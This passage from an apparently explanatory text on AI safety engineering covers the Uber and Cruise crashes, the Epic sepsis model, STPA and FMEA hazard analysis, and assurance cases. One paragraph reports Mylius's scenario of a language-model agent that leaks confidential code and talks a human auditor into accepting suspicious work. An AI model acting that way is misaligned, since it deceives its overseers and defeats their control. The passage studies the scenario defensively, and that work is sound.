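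The final findings only partly fit her account. Vasquez had more control in the last few seconds than the operators at Three Mile Island, because she had a clear view of the road and a brake pedal, so it is not a mistake to hold her partly responsible. But Uber had much more control over the conditions that made her inattention likely and its consequences fatal. The prosecution dealt only with Vasquez, the person nearest to the crash. The NTSB listed her first among the causes, but addressed all six of its recommendations to Uber, regulators and the states.

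Experiments give mixed support to the idea that people blame the human more readily than the machine. The British Psychological Society describes an online study by Niek Beckers and colleagues in which participants put most of the blame on drivers of partially automated cars, even for crashes the researchers think no driver could reasonably have avoided. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found that participants blamed whichever party had broken a norm, and blamed humans and machines equally for doing so. Blaming one party more also led them to blame the other less.

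The Tempe crash doesn't help us choose between these findings. Vasquez broke a rule by not watching the road, so we would expect people to blame her under either one. Under the second, her conduct may also have reduced how much people blamed the car. A better test would be an accident in which the operator had followed every instruction. The hospital's duty nurse could be in that position if the alarm stayed silent and a patient died. She would be the last person who could have checked on him, even if hospital policy told her to rely on the alarm.

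### A collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a company owned by General Motors (GM). The taxi also hit her, then pulled forward and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to find the technical causes, and Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises the findings. The taxi could not have predicted the first collision, which happened one car length ahead in the next lane. Its sensors detected that collision, and it slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it hit the woman. The system then failed to detect where she was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong. As a result, the car kept moving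 when it should have made an emergency stop.

Pulling over after a minor collision is normally sensible because it clears the road, but it was dangerous here because the system was wrong about what had happened. The designers in Tempe had also chosen a response that seemed reasonable in general, a pause to avoid braking for false alarms. The pause made matters worse because the software had misread the scene.

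On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. According to Cruise, one of the department's reasons was that the company had failed to disclose, at a meeting the morning after the crash, that its car had moved forward and dragged the woman.

The car's cameras had recorded the dragging. Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024) reports that Cruise tried to send regulators the full 45-second video, but only part of it got through. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated the company's dealings with regulators, attributed this to internet connection problems. Someone who knew only about the first seconds would have concluded, correctly, that a human driver had caused the collision and that the taxi could hardly have avoided the woman, but would not have known that the taxi itself then injured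 her further.

Disclosure was uneven. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that Cruise did mention the dragging in a later written report to the federal safety regulator. He also points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM. Quinn Emanuel quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but reported nothing about GM's.

Outsiders have had to rely largely on documents that Cruise commissioned. Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, based his analysis of the crash mainly on the law firm's 109-page report, which concentrates on who knew and said what, and Exponent's 86-page report, which is public only in redacted form. The Tempe investigators also relied on data from the company involved, Uber, but they worked for a public agency, could compare some of the data with Volvo's, and published criticisms of everyone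 involved. The commissioned reports may be equally accurate, but readers have fewer ways to check them.

Cruise's chief executive resigned, the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff, and the US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened inquiries, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). A regulator that permits driverless cars relies on the operator to report what those cars do. The regulator had reason to examine Cruise's software after the crash, and the meeting the next morning also led it to doubt anything Cruise might say about a repair.

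### A sepsis model in different hospitals

Some failures cannot be tied to a particular date. Epic, which supplies hospitals with electronic patient records, also supplies a model that alerts staff to patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment saves lives. Researchers learned about this model's weaknesses, for example, by comparing its scores with what happened to large numbers of patients.

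Their usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, which is quite good. A hospital that had not run its own test could not know which result to expect.

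Epic has since produced a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. These are much higher than the first version's AUCs, but researchers tested the two versions in different hospitals, possibly with different methods, so the difference does not show how much the model improved. The second version's performance still varied considerably between institutions, and most of its many alerts were false.

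A model can rank patients well and still give mostly false alerts, because sepsis is uncommon. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients develop it, and that the model gives an alert for 40 of them and for 150 of the other 950. The model detects 80 per cent of the cases and gives no alert for 84 per cent of the patients without sepsis. But a nurse who answers all 190 alerts will find sepsis in only 40 patients, or 21 per cent.

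The result also depends on how researchers combine each patient's scores. The model updates its score throughout a patient's stay, and many evaluations use one result per patient, such as the highest score. A patient scored every hour for five days has 120 scores. If only the highest counts, researchers can credit the model for a score that rose after a doctor had already recognised the sepsis and started treatment. A longer stay also gives a patient without sepsis more chances of getting a high score by accident. Two teams could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model from the same records, and this may explain some of the variation in the early results.

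Other explanations are that hospitals treat different kinds of patient, record their observations differently or define sepsis differently. An AUC does not show which explanation is right. The investigators in Tempe could trace step by step how the software responded to one woman, whereas a validation study of this kind measures how well the model works overall, not why it missed a particular patient. The study of the second version recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients.

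### Which failures get investigated

Herzberg's death was the first to involve an autonomous test vehicle, and federal investigators were in Tempe within days. The NTSB devotes one paragraph to the 37 less serious crashes and incidents that Uber's test cars were in while driving themselves between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the test car.

The near misses would probably have been more useful. Operators often met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and when an operator braked for one, the software might or might not have avoided the pedestrian on its own. Operators could mark such a takeover as "critical" on their tablets. Counting those takeovers and simulating what the software would have done without them could have revealed the weakness before anyone died.

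Uber's cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and none of the 37 earlier incidents involved a car hitting a pedestrian. Even if the trips were independent, that record would rule out only death rates above about one in 16,700 trips. It also reflected the combined performance of the software and its human operators, and for most of the period each car had two operators.

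Because investigations begin with harm, they cannot show how much a suspected cause raises the risk. Suppose investigators study 20 fatal crashes of test cars and find that the operator was looking at a phone in 15 of them. If operators also look at their phones on three-quarters of the trips that end safely, these figures are no evidence that phone use makes a crash more likely. Phone use is very probably dangerous, but measuring how dangerous requires information about the safe trips. Uber filmed its operators but usually checked the footage only after someone had reported a possible violation. It identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, but the number of others who broke it is unknown.

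The published cases also over-represent failures that are easy to see. When a car hits someone, there is a known time and place, witnesses and usually video. The first Therac-25 overdose left a patient in pain and a display showing that no dose had been given. The hospital's alarm left even less evidence when it gave the 84-year-old woman a score of 0.52 and did not go off. Staff would probably record her decline as the course of her illness, and nobody would have a reason to investigate.

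## Hazard analysis before deployment

Hazard analysis tries to find a system's weaknesses before anyone is hurt, by working out systematically how the system could cause harm. The weakness in how Uber's software treated pedestrians came to light only after a death in Tempe. Engineers have traditionally looked for hazards by considering how each part might break. That approach can miss accidents in which no part breaks, like the one at the hospital, where the alarm stayed silent although the software and the threshold both worked as people had set them to.

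### Accidents in which no part breaks

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are so complex and tightly connected that several failures will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw. He thought such combinations were common, even though engineers may calculate that they are almost impossible, and that backup equipment could help cause them. Jatho and colleagues follow Leveson, who goes further and argues that making each component more reliable does not necessarily make the system safer, because sound components can cause an accident through their interaction.

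The usual example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which disappeared during its descent in December 1999. A sensor in each of its three legs was meant to detect touchdown so that the software could shut down the engines. Tests described in SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* showed that the sensors could give a false signal when the legs unfolded, while the lander was still on its parachute. The software treated a signal as a touchdown if it lasted for two consecutive readings. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, the software began to use the sensor data at a height of 40 metres. After a false signal, it would have shut down the engines at once at that height, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 50 mph. No flight data confirm this, so other causes remain possible.

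Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Beginner Introduction* sums up the loss of Mars Polar Lander as "No component failed!" The legs unfolded, the sensors reacted to the movement, and the software followed its rule. But Spaceflight Now quotes a reviewer, Young, saying that the designers should have made the software ignore false signals. Accounts of the requirements also differ. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) states that they did not include immunity to momentary signals. Dr. Dobb's reports that they did but did not describe the signals, so the programmers did not allow for them properly.

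According to both accounts, the programmers lacked a precise description of something that other engineers on the project knew about. Avižienis and colleagues would place the fault in the specification. The claim that no component failed is therefore true only if meeting the written requirements counts as success.

A full-scale test before launch could have exposed the problem, but the touchdown sensors were wired incorrectly, so they gave no signal. The engineers corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test.

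### Starting from the components

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list what each part or step of a system has to do and each way it could go wrong, called a failure mode. They score every failure mode from 1 to 10 for the severity of its effect, the likelihood of its cause and the chance of detecting it. They multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number and deal with the highest numbers first. Rismani and colleagues describe the detection score as rising with the chance of detection, but the product makes sense as a measure of risk only if failures that are hard to detect score higher.

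At the hospital, analysts might score a missing blood result 8 for severity, 3 for likelihood and 9 for difficulty of detection, because nothing warns the nurse. Multiplying these scores gives 216. A flat phone battery, with scores of 8, 5 and 2, gets 80, so the missing result takes priority. Such rankings can mislead. A rare, obvious failure that kills someone (10, 2 and 2) gets 40, which ranks it below a minor nuisance (2, 5 and 5) that gets 50.

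FMEA might have saved the lander if an analyst had listed a false touchdown signal as one of the sensor's failure modes. It would be less likely to reveal the danger of the hospital's raised threshold, because the threshold had the value the manager chose. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, makes a similar criticism of fault trees, which engineers use to work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. He says the technique overlooks flawed requirements and harmful interactions between components.

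### Starting from the losses

Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from the harm people want to prevent. Her *Engineering a Safer World* sets out the theory, and Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) is the practical manual. The method treats safety as a problem of control, meaning that accidents happen when people and equipment do not keep the system within safe limits. It has four steps.

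The analysts first list the losses that stakeholders find unacceptable, then identify hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. One loss at the hospital is the death of a patient whom earlier treatment would have saved. The hazard is that a patient is deteriorating and no clinician knows. Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that when a patient deteriorates, a clinician must find out in time to act. Because the analysts define the hazard without referring to the model or the alarm, it covers patients who go unnoticed for any reason.

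In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs whom. Each controller, which may be a person, a team or a program, issues control actions and receives feedback about their effects. At the hospital, the software alerts the nurse, the nurse calls the doctor, the manager sets the threshold and the developers retrain the model. The manager hears about false alarms because nurses complain, but nobody tells her about alarms that should have sounded and did not. The analysts could notice this missing feedback while drawing the diagram, before the manager changed the threshold.

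The third step is to look for unsafe control actions. The analysts ask of each action whether a hazard could arise if the controller does not give it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or gives too much or too little of it. For two of the hospital's control actions, the answers might be:

| | The software sends an alarm | The manager raises the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | A patient gets worse and nobody comes | Nurses get so many false alarms that they stop answering |
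| Given | The nurse leaves a sick patient to see a healthy one | Patients with middling scores no longer set off the alarm |
| Wrong time or order | The alarm sounds too late for treatment to help | She raises it before anyone has checked which patients this affects |
| Too much or too little | The alarm stops before the nurse notices it | She raises it further than she needs to |

The method's last question is usually whether an action stops too soon or goes on too long. Jatho and colleagues instead ask about the amount, which suits scores and thresholds.

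Uber's one-second wait before emergency braking addressed only one of these questions: what happens if the car brakes when it should not. Under STPA, the engineers would also have had to ask what could happen if it braked too late.

In the final step, the analysts construct loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might take an unsafe action or why a safe action might have no effect. A common reason is a mistake in the process model, the term *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) uses for the controller's beliefs about the process it controls. The hospital manager gets no feedback about missed patients, so she sees only the benefits of a higher threshold. The higher threshold and a missing blood result then together silence the alarm.

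The analysts can now write requirements. The manager must see an estimate of how many more patients a higher threshold would miss, and the software must alert the nurse when a blood result is missing. The analysts can treat the developers' decisions the same way, including the decision to retrain one of two entangled models.

### Drug-risk scores and police facial recognition

Jatho and colleagues tested whether STPA could reveal social and ethical harms as well as physical ones. They applied it to the scores that many US doctors and pharmacists use to judge a patient's risk of misusing prescription drugs, and to police facial recognition. Five machine-learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert analysed the drug scores. Four machine-learning researchers and an STPA expert analysed facial recognition. Four people worked on both analyses.

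Neither team had access to the data or the version of the system in use. For the drug scores, they relied on operating manuals, descriptions of pharmacy work, legal references, training documents and research that re-created similar models. For facial recognition, they used patents, company descriptions, legal requirements, government testimony and documentation for programmers.

They first listed about 30 losses from the drug scores, merged them into five kinds, and then identified 11 hazards. They examined two of the system's seven main control loops and found 13 unsafe control actions. For facial recognition, they concentrated on the developers' decisions and found 21 hazards and 32 unsafe control actions.

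The most important finding was that the drug scores, which were supposed to prevent overdoses, actually targeted drug diversion, the illegal distribution or misuse of prescribed drugs. The control structure suggested how reducing diversion might make overdoses more likely. A doctor who sees a high score may refuse treatment, and a patient in pain may then buy drugs illegally, without a doctor or pharmacist to watch for an overdose. Doctors may also turn patients away to protect themselves, because the system adds up the scores of each doctor's patients.

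Diversion and opioid prescribing fell across the country as states adopted these programmes, while overdose deaths rose. This is consistent with the concern, but it doesn't show that the scores caused any deaths, because many other things changed in those years, including the supply of illegal fentanyl.

Other researchers had already identified the mismatch. Jatho and colleagues say that this took substantial work, whereas they found it in the first steps of STPA. But Jatho's team had read research on these models, so the case does not show that analysts new to the subject would have found the problem. A blind audit would test that better.

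The teams also considered how often the hazards would occur. In a re-created model, only 11 per cent of patients with scores in the top 1 per cent needed the intervention. They made up 37 per cent of all patients who needed it. If the model flagged the top 1 per cent of 100,000 patients, it would flag 890 who did not need the intervention and miss about 187 who did.

The facial recognition study includes an example that can be followed from a developer's decision to a wrongful arrest:

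| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Control action | The development team defines what counts as success |
| Unsafe control action | The team does not include the harm of accusing an innocent person |
| Hazard | An investigator has too much confidence in a match |
| Loss scenario | The system suggests someone who looks like the culprit, a witness mistakenly agrees, and the police get a warrant |
| Losses | Injustice, lost opportunities and lower confidence in the justice system |
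| Requirement | The team must set a limit on false matches for each demographic group, test it on a database as large as the police will search, and show investigators the results |

Everything in the table comes from Jatho and colleagues except the requirement, which is one of several that would follow from the rest. If someone later proposes removing the test results from the investigator's screen, the table shows which losses those results were meant to prevent. The same links can also provide claims for an assurance case.

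Some decisions are hazardous either way. If nobody updates the database of photographs, it becomes less useful as people age. But every update could introduce mislabelled or altered photographs. The analysis shows that both choices need safeguards, though it doesn't determine how often to update the database.

### What practitioners thought

Between June and August 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who assessed the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. The researchers introduced each method in about five minutes, with a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it for about ten minutes.

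Participants said both methods would bring useful structure to their work, which many of them did without a standard procedure. Some noticed that FMEA gave them no systematic way to think about how people would interact with a system. They liked that STPA begins with stakeholders and losses, but expected it to require more coordination between teams. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Others wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before they would try it.

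Drawing the control structure may be especially hard. One research scientist said it was very difficult to get people to write down a model of an entire machine-learning system. Participants also questioned how either method would work for a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, whose developers do not know all the ways people will use it.

These were first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering, most of whom came from large multinational companies. They show what might prevent companies from adopting the methods, but not whether the methods find hazards. Rismani and colleagues call for studies to test this. They also point out that people cannot use a hazard analysis to decide whether a technology should exist. For example, the analysis might make software that classifies people by gender slightly safer without addressing the objection to automating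 such judgements at all.

### Language-model agents and learned controllers

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to a company that uses a language-model agent for its own research and wants to prevent the agent from leaking confidential code. Other researchers had already sketched a safety argument for this situation. Mylius started from a list of 18 hazards and examined four unsafe control actions in detail.

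In one scenario, the security team detects an attempted leak but delays the shutdown because the company wants the research finished and the team lacks the authority to insist on it. In another, the agent persuades a human auditor that suspicious work is harmless. This can happen only if the agent's arguments can reach the auditor and the auditor is open to persuasion, so someone who checked only the software or only the auditor's training could miss the danger.

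Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that an unstructured analysis might miss. But the earlier sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so its gaps are weak evidence for STPA. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes, and recommends trying STPA on a real system with information from its developers.

Applying STPA to the inside of a learned model is harder because the model has no separate parts with separate tasks. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) propose a way around this for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. They trained a simulated delivery drone on a whole mission but analysed the mission in three phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. For obstacle avoidance, they asked what would happen if the drone failed to avoid an obstacle,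 swerved when there was none, or reacted too late or too weakly. They then varied the wind and the obstacles to see when these errors occurred.

In still air, the drone got past a single tree every time. Its success rate fell to 95 per cent in a wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55 per cent at 9 and 40 per cent at 18. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute the failures at 9 metres per second mainly to the network reacting too strongly or too weakly, but they say they cannot fully explain why it did so.

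The drone was also supposed to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, but it came closer even in still air, where its success rate was 100 per cent. The analysts had defined flying that close as hazardous. Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions like those of its training, with winds up to 4.5 metres per second. If the 95 per cent success rate comes from 20 flights, as in the conditions for which they show flight paths, one flight failed. At 95 per cent confidence, that result is consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 22 per cent. They later added wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles to the training, but have not reported the results.

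### How well the method works

Jatho and colleagues say that the analysts' expertise affects the results of STPA much more than it affects those of a conventional safety analysis. The four questions make it harder to overlook a control action already in the diagram, but the analysts still have to decide what to include in the diagram. Without their sociologist, the team might have listed fewer losses for patients.

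If two teams analyse the same system separately, comparing their results gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Suppose the first team finds 30 unsafe control actions and the second finds 24, with 18 on both lists. The first team has found three-quarters of the second team's list. If it found the same share of all the unsafe control actions, there are about 40, and the two teams together have found 36. The true number is probably higher, because both teams are likely to miss actions that are hard to imagine.

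Analysts can also identify too many hazards. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used a language model to help apply STPA to a simple app that recommends walking trails. They identified 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and merged the hazards into 50. Some hazards were serious, such as recommending a trail in dangerous conditions, while others involved only poor personalisation.

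The language model analysed all the losses in a few minutes for less than two dollars, but people still had to judge which results mattered. Hong and colleagues warn that developers may rely too heavily on such help and analyse hazards superficially. They did find a weakness in their own design, which included a dashboard for monitoring the app but nothing to make sure anyone looked at it.

STPA gives analysts no probabilities for ranking such a list. Two hazards that could each kill a patient look equally important in the analysis, even if one arises every week and the other once in a century. Mylius replies that there is little data on the risks of the most advanced AI, and that expert judgement may be the best guide to severe events without precedent. This is reasonable for an AI company facing a new kind of failure, but less convincing for a hospital, which can count how often blood results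 go missing and use the count to decide what to repair first.

Mylius also answers the objection that STPA takes too much time. Analysts can begin with the worst losses, reuse parts of the control structure for other products and update the analysis when the system changes. Someone who already works in system safety could learn the method within a few weeks. As evidence that a modest effort can be useful, Mylius cites a pilot at Google, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects that had led to at least four major incidents. According to Google, doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented those incidents.

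Google made that judgement about its own work, with hindsight. The pilot also concerned the reliability of a service rather than harm from machine learning. Most importantly, the pilot does not show what the same two engineers would have found in five months with FMEA, or by reading old incident reports. None of the applications to machine learning described here includes such a comparison either. Mylius suggests that AI companies run small trials and compare the results with the hazards their current methods have found. For a fair comparison, the people using each method would need similar experience and the same amount of time.

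## Assurance cases

A hazard analysis gives the hospital a list of requirements for the alarm system. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system meets those requirements and that meeting them is enough to make it acceptable for a stated use in stated conditions. When the argument concerns safety, engineers call it a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as "structured, defensible arguments" that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

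### Claims, argument and evidence

In the scheme that Bloomfield and colleagues use for their templates, a claim is a statement that the system, or part of it, has a certain property. Evidence consists of facts such as test results, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. A claim without support is an assumption.

"The system is adequately safe" is too vague for any test to confirm or refute, so the people writing the case have to develop it into claims that a test can reach. Bloomfield and colleagues allow five kinds of step, which came out of an analysis of real safety cases:

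- concretion makes a claim more precise, for example by replacing "safe" with a limit on the number of patients whom staff find too late;
- decomposition divides a claim into parts, such as one for each ward;
- substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing, such as stored records in place of future patients;
- calculation or proof derives a value, such as an upper bound on the failure rate;
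- evidence incorporation connects a claim directly to a test result.

Every step in an assurance case needs a side claim to justify it. For example, substituting stored records for future patients is sound only if future patients will resemble the ones in the records. If that side claim is false, the case fails even if every test result in it is correct.

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or the step that supports it. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim false, such as a month in which the alarm missed half the patients who got worse. An undercutting defeater only removes support for the claim. If the hospital learned that the developers had trained the model on the test records, the test would no longer be a reason to believe the claim, though the claim might still be true.

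### A small case for the hospital alarm

The hospital's top claim might be that the alarm system, with version 4 of the model and a threshold of 0.60, is acceptably safe on its adult general wards for the next 12 months as an addition to the nurses' scheduled checks. "Acceptably safe" here means that staff find no more patients too late than they did in the year before the alarm arrived. Three sub-claims support it:

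| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm warns of at least 80 per cent of deteriorations | In a silent trial, the software scored patients without sounding alarms. It would have warned of 172 of the 200 who went to intensive care | The trial counted only patients who went to intensive care, and doctors seldom move very old patients there |
| Nurses act on alarms and still make their scheduled checks | Alarm logs and observation charts from the first three months of use | Nurses may check less often once they are used to the alarm |
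| Staff can find the causes of failures and act on them | Engineers planted ten faults, and investigators who did not know what they were found and corrected all ten within a week | Real faults may be harder to find, and nobody investigates a failure that nobody notices |

The argument depends most on the claim about the nurses. The alarm supplements the scheduled checks, so a missed alarm leaves a patient worse off than before only if the nurse has come to check less often.

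In the claim about causes, "cause" has to include things like a missing blood result, a changed threshold or a gap in the training records, because the investigators cannot trace a requirement to particular parameters of the model. The exercise supports the claim only weakly, since a team that finds all ten planted faults might still, at 95 per cent confidence, miss up to 26 per cent of similar faults. To catch failures that nobody notices, the hospital could review every unplanned transfer and every death on the wards each month, whether or not an alarm sounded.

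Inferring the top claim from the three sub-claims requires a side claim that together they are sufficient, which is not quite true. If the hospital's phone network goes down one night, no alarm arrives, even though the model may score every patient correctly, the nurses may act on every alarm they receive, and the engineers may find the fault by morning. The hospital would have to widen the claim about the nurses to cover alarm delivery. An analyst could catch this gap by comparing the sub-claims with the hazard identified using STPA, a patient getting worse without any clinician knowing.

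### The stages of AMLAS

The sub-claim about detection depends mostly on the model. The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, or AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published in 2021, is a method for building this part of a case. It has six stages, each of which ends with a piece of the argument as well as the documents that support it:

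| Stage | What the team must produce | Doubt it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | A description of the system, its surroundings and the model's role, with the safety requirements that fall to the model | Does the model's performance have anything to do with a real hazard? |
| Requirements | Measurable targets for performance and robustness, and a check that they capture the safety requirements | Could the model meet its targets and still leave patients in danger? |
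| Data | Requirements for the data, separate sets for development, internal testing and verification, and a log of how the team collected them | Do the records represent the patients? |
| Learning | The model, a log of the choices behind it, and internal test results | Why this model, and does it do well only on records it has seen? |
| Verification | Test results on data that the developers did not have during training, and a log of the tests | Does the model meet its targets on new cases? |
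| Deployment | Tests of the model inside the whole system, and a log of its erroneous behaviour | Does it still work among real equipment and people? |

At the hospital, the requirements stage would turn "protect older patients equally well" into a detection rate for patients over 80 and a limit on how far a score may move when a reading is slightly wrong. At the data stage, AMLAS calls for requirements on relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. A team that took accuracy seriously would have to ask whether transfer to intensive care is an accurate label for illness. If verification later shows that the model does badly on older patients, the team returns to an earlier stage and repeats the work from there.

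The log of erroneous behaviour lets the rest of the system compensate, for example by alerting the nurse when a blood result is missing.

AMLAS starts from the safety requirements of the whole system, so a team that follows every stage will still overlook any hazard that the earlier analysis missed. It also barely covers how the nurses' habits may change.

### Judging confidence

Bloomfield and the computer scientist John Rushby set out a stricter way of building and reviewing such arguments in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They want a case to be indefeasible, meaning that the reviewers have looked hard for doubts and believe that no credible new information would change the decision. Reviewers record each doubt as a defeater and investigate it. If the doubt is justified, the developers must change the system or the case. If not, they add an argument that refutes it and leave both in the case,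 so that later reviewers can see it was considered. Some doubts remain that nobody can settle, and someone must explicitly decide that they are small enough to accept.

Suppose a reviewer at the hospital investigates the defeater about very old patients. She reads ward notes from the silent trial and finds 30 patients over 80 who got seriously worse but never went to intensive care. The software would have warned of nine of them. Including these patients lowers the alarm's detection rate from 86 per cent to 79 per cent (181 of 230). The defeater was at first only a reason to doubt the test, but now there is reason to think the claim is false. The hospital can retrain the model on better labels, or limit the claim to patients under 80 and tell the nurses not to rely on the alarm for anyone older.

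Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A survey in which nurses call the alarm helpful adds little, since nurses might well say so whether the alarm detected 90 per cent of deteriorations or 60. A silent trial is much better at distinguishing between those two detection rates.

Reviewers can multiply the probabilities of the sub-claims to get a single figure for the whole case only if the sub-claims are independent. If they are 95 per cent confident of each of three independent sub-claims, the figure is 86 per cent. But if all three depend on the same logs, and the only serious doubt is whether the logs are accurate, then the three are true or false together and the right figure is 95 per cent. The right figure may also be lower than the product. For example, a low threshold helps the alarm detect enough patients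 but makes nurses less likely to answer every alarm, which may reduce the chance that both claims hold.

The error grows with the number of claims. If twenty sub-claims each have a 95 per cent probability of being true, multiplying them gives 36 per cent. But without knowing how the sub-claims depend on one another, reviewers can conclude only that the probability that all are true lies between 0 and 95 per cent. An author could also raise the product without new evidence by merging the twenty claims into five and assigning each 95 per cent. The product also omits any hazards that nobody identified.

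Graydon and Holloway (2017), at NASA, reviewed published techniques for calculating confidence in assurance arguments, many of them more elaborate than multiplication, and showed that they can give implausible results. Bloomfield and colleagues call the "calculus of confidence" a research topic. They say that in many cases reviewers can only work on the defeaters until none seems a significant source of doubt, and then describe their confidence in words such as "adequate".

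### What a case can demand of the records

The sub-claim about finding causes gives the hospital grounds for insisting on particular records. Each of the following requirements would have helped in one of the failures described earlier:

- **Versioned data and models.** The hospital must be able to tell exactly which model, settings and training data produced a score. Liu and Chen could not do this for their trading system.
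- **Reproducible runs.** The developers must be able to repeat a training run exactly, including its random starting weights, and to rerun any night's scores. Without this, nobody can carry out the counterfactual test.
- **Logged decisions.** When the manager raises the threshold, the log must show who did it, when, why, and what evidence she had.
- **A named owner for each claim.** Someone has to watch for new defeaters, and must have the authority to act on them.
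- **Conditions that withdraw the claim.** The case must state in advance what would end the hospital's reliance, such as new oxygen sensors, an unapproved threshold or too many missed patients.

A stricter condition for withdrawing a claim detects a decline in performance sooner but also withdraws sound claims more often. Suppose about 20 patients get worse each month, and the hospital will withdraw the detection claim if the alarm misses eight or more of them. If the true detection rate is exactly 80 per cent, chance alone will trigger a withdrawal in about 3 per cent of months, so the probability of at least one false withdrawal in a year is about 32 per cent. If the rate has fallen to 60 per cent, the hospital has only a 58 per cent chance of withdrawing the claim in the first month. The hospital also needs a plan for what the nurses do after a withdrawal, because without one the manager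 will be reluctant to withdraw the claim.

Version numbers alone may not identify a model. Azarang distinguishes a label such as "version 4", which people maintain by convention, from a fingerprint, which a computer calculates from the contents and which changes whenever the contents change. Of the 27 platforms for AI models and agents in his survey, 16 record a fixed version of the model and its instructions by default, but they identify it by a number or name rather than a fingerprint. On one platform, a team's routing rules can change which model answers without a new release. He also cites research on the largest public collection of models, where about 41 per cent of changes to the models' parameters appeared in neither the name nor the documentation.

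### Why complete records do not justify a decision

Azarang separates three questions about a release. Provenance concerns where something came from, and traceability concerns how things are related. Justifiability concerns whether the evidence available at the time supported the decision to release, and it is the only one of the three questions that can be answered "no".

He sets four conditions for a justifiable release. The software released must be the software that people tested. The model version, instructions, tools and settings must also match those used in testing. The evidence must come from that combination, not a predecessor. Finally, someone with the authority to do so must have approved exactly what goes into use, after the evidence existed.

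Suppose the hospital's records show that the manager approved version 4 on Monday and that the developers finished testing it on Wednesday. The records are complete, and anyone can trace the model to its data, the test to the model and the approval to the manager, yet the manager approved the model without evidence. Azarang found no platform or framework that checks whether an approval came after the evidence it relies on. Many could not make this check, because only eight of the 27 AI platforms record by default who approved a release and when. Of the 20 platforms for releasing conventional software, 13 do.

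The hospital's decision could meet all four conditions and still be a bad one. The developers could test the right version and the manager could approve it in the right order, but the test would still miss very old patients whom doctors never moved to intensive care. Azarang accepts that his check on approvals does not show whether the approver thought about the decision. Software can compare fingerprints and dates, but people who understand wards must judge the side claims, such as whether the label measures illness. Azarang cites Rushby, who similarly separates doubts about logic, which a computer can largely check, from doubts about the world, which require experience.

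Azarang's argument is conceptual, and he has not tested whether releases that meet his conditions turn out better. He examined 30 public software projects, 15 of which he chose because they had adopted tools for producing signed records of how they built their software. He could check only seven of those 15, and in five the published records confirmed what the project had promised. Seven others had published only source code, with no built files to compare with a signed record. An AI system did much of the grading twice, and the two passes agreed on what the projects had achieved in only 19 of the 30 cases, although both identified the same five successes.

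### Objections to assurance cases

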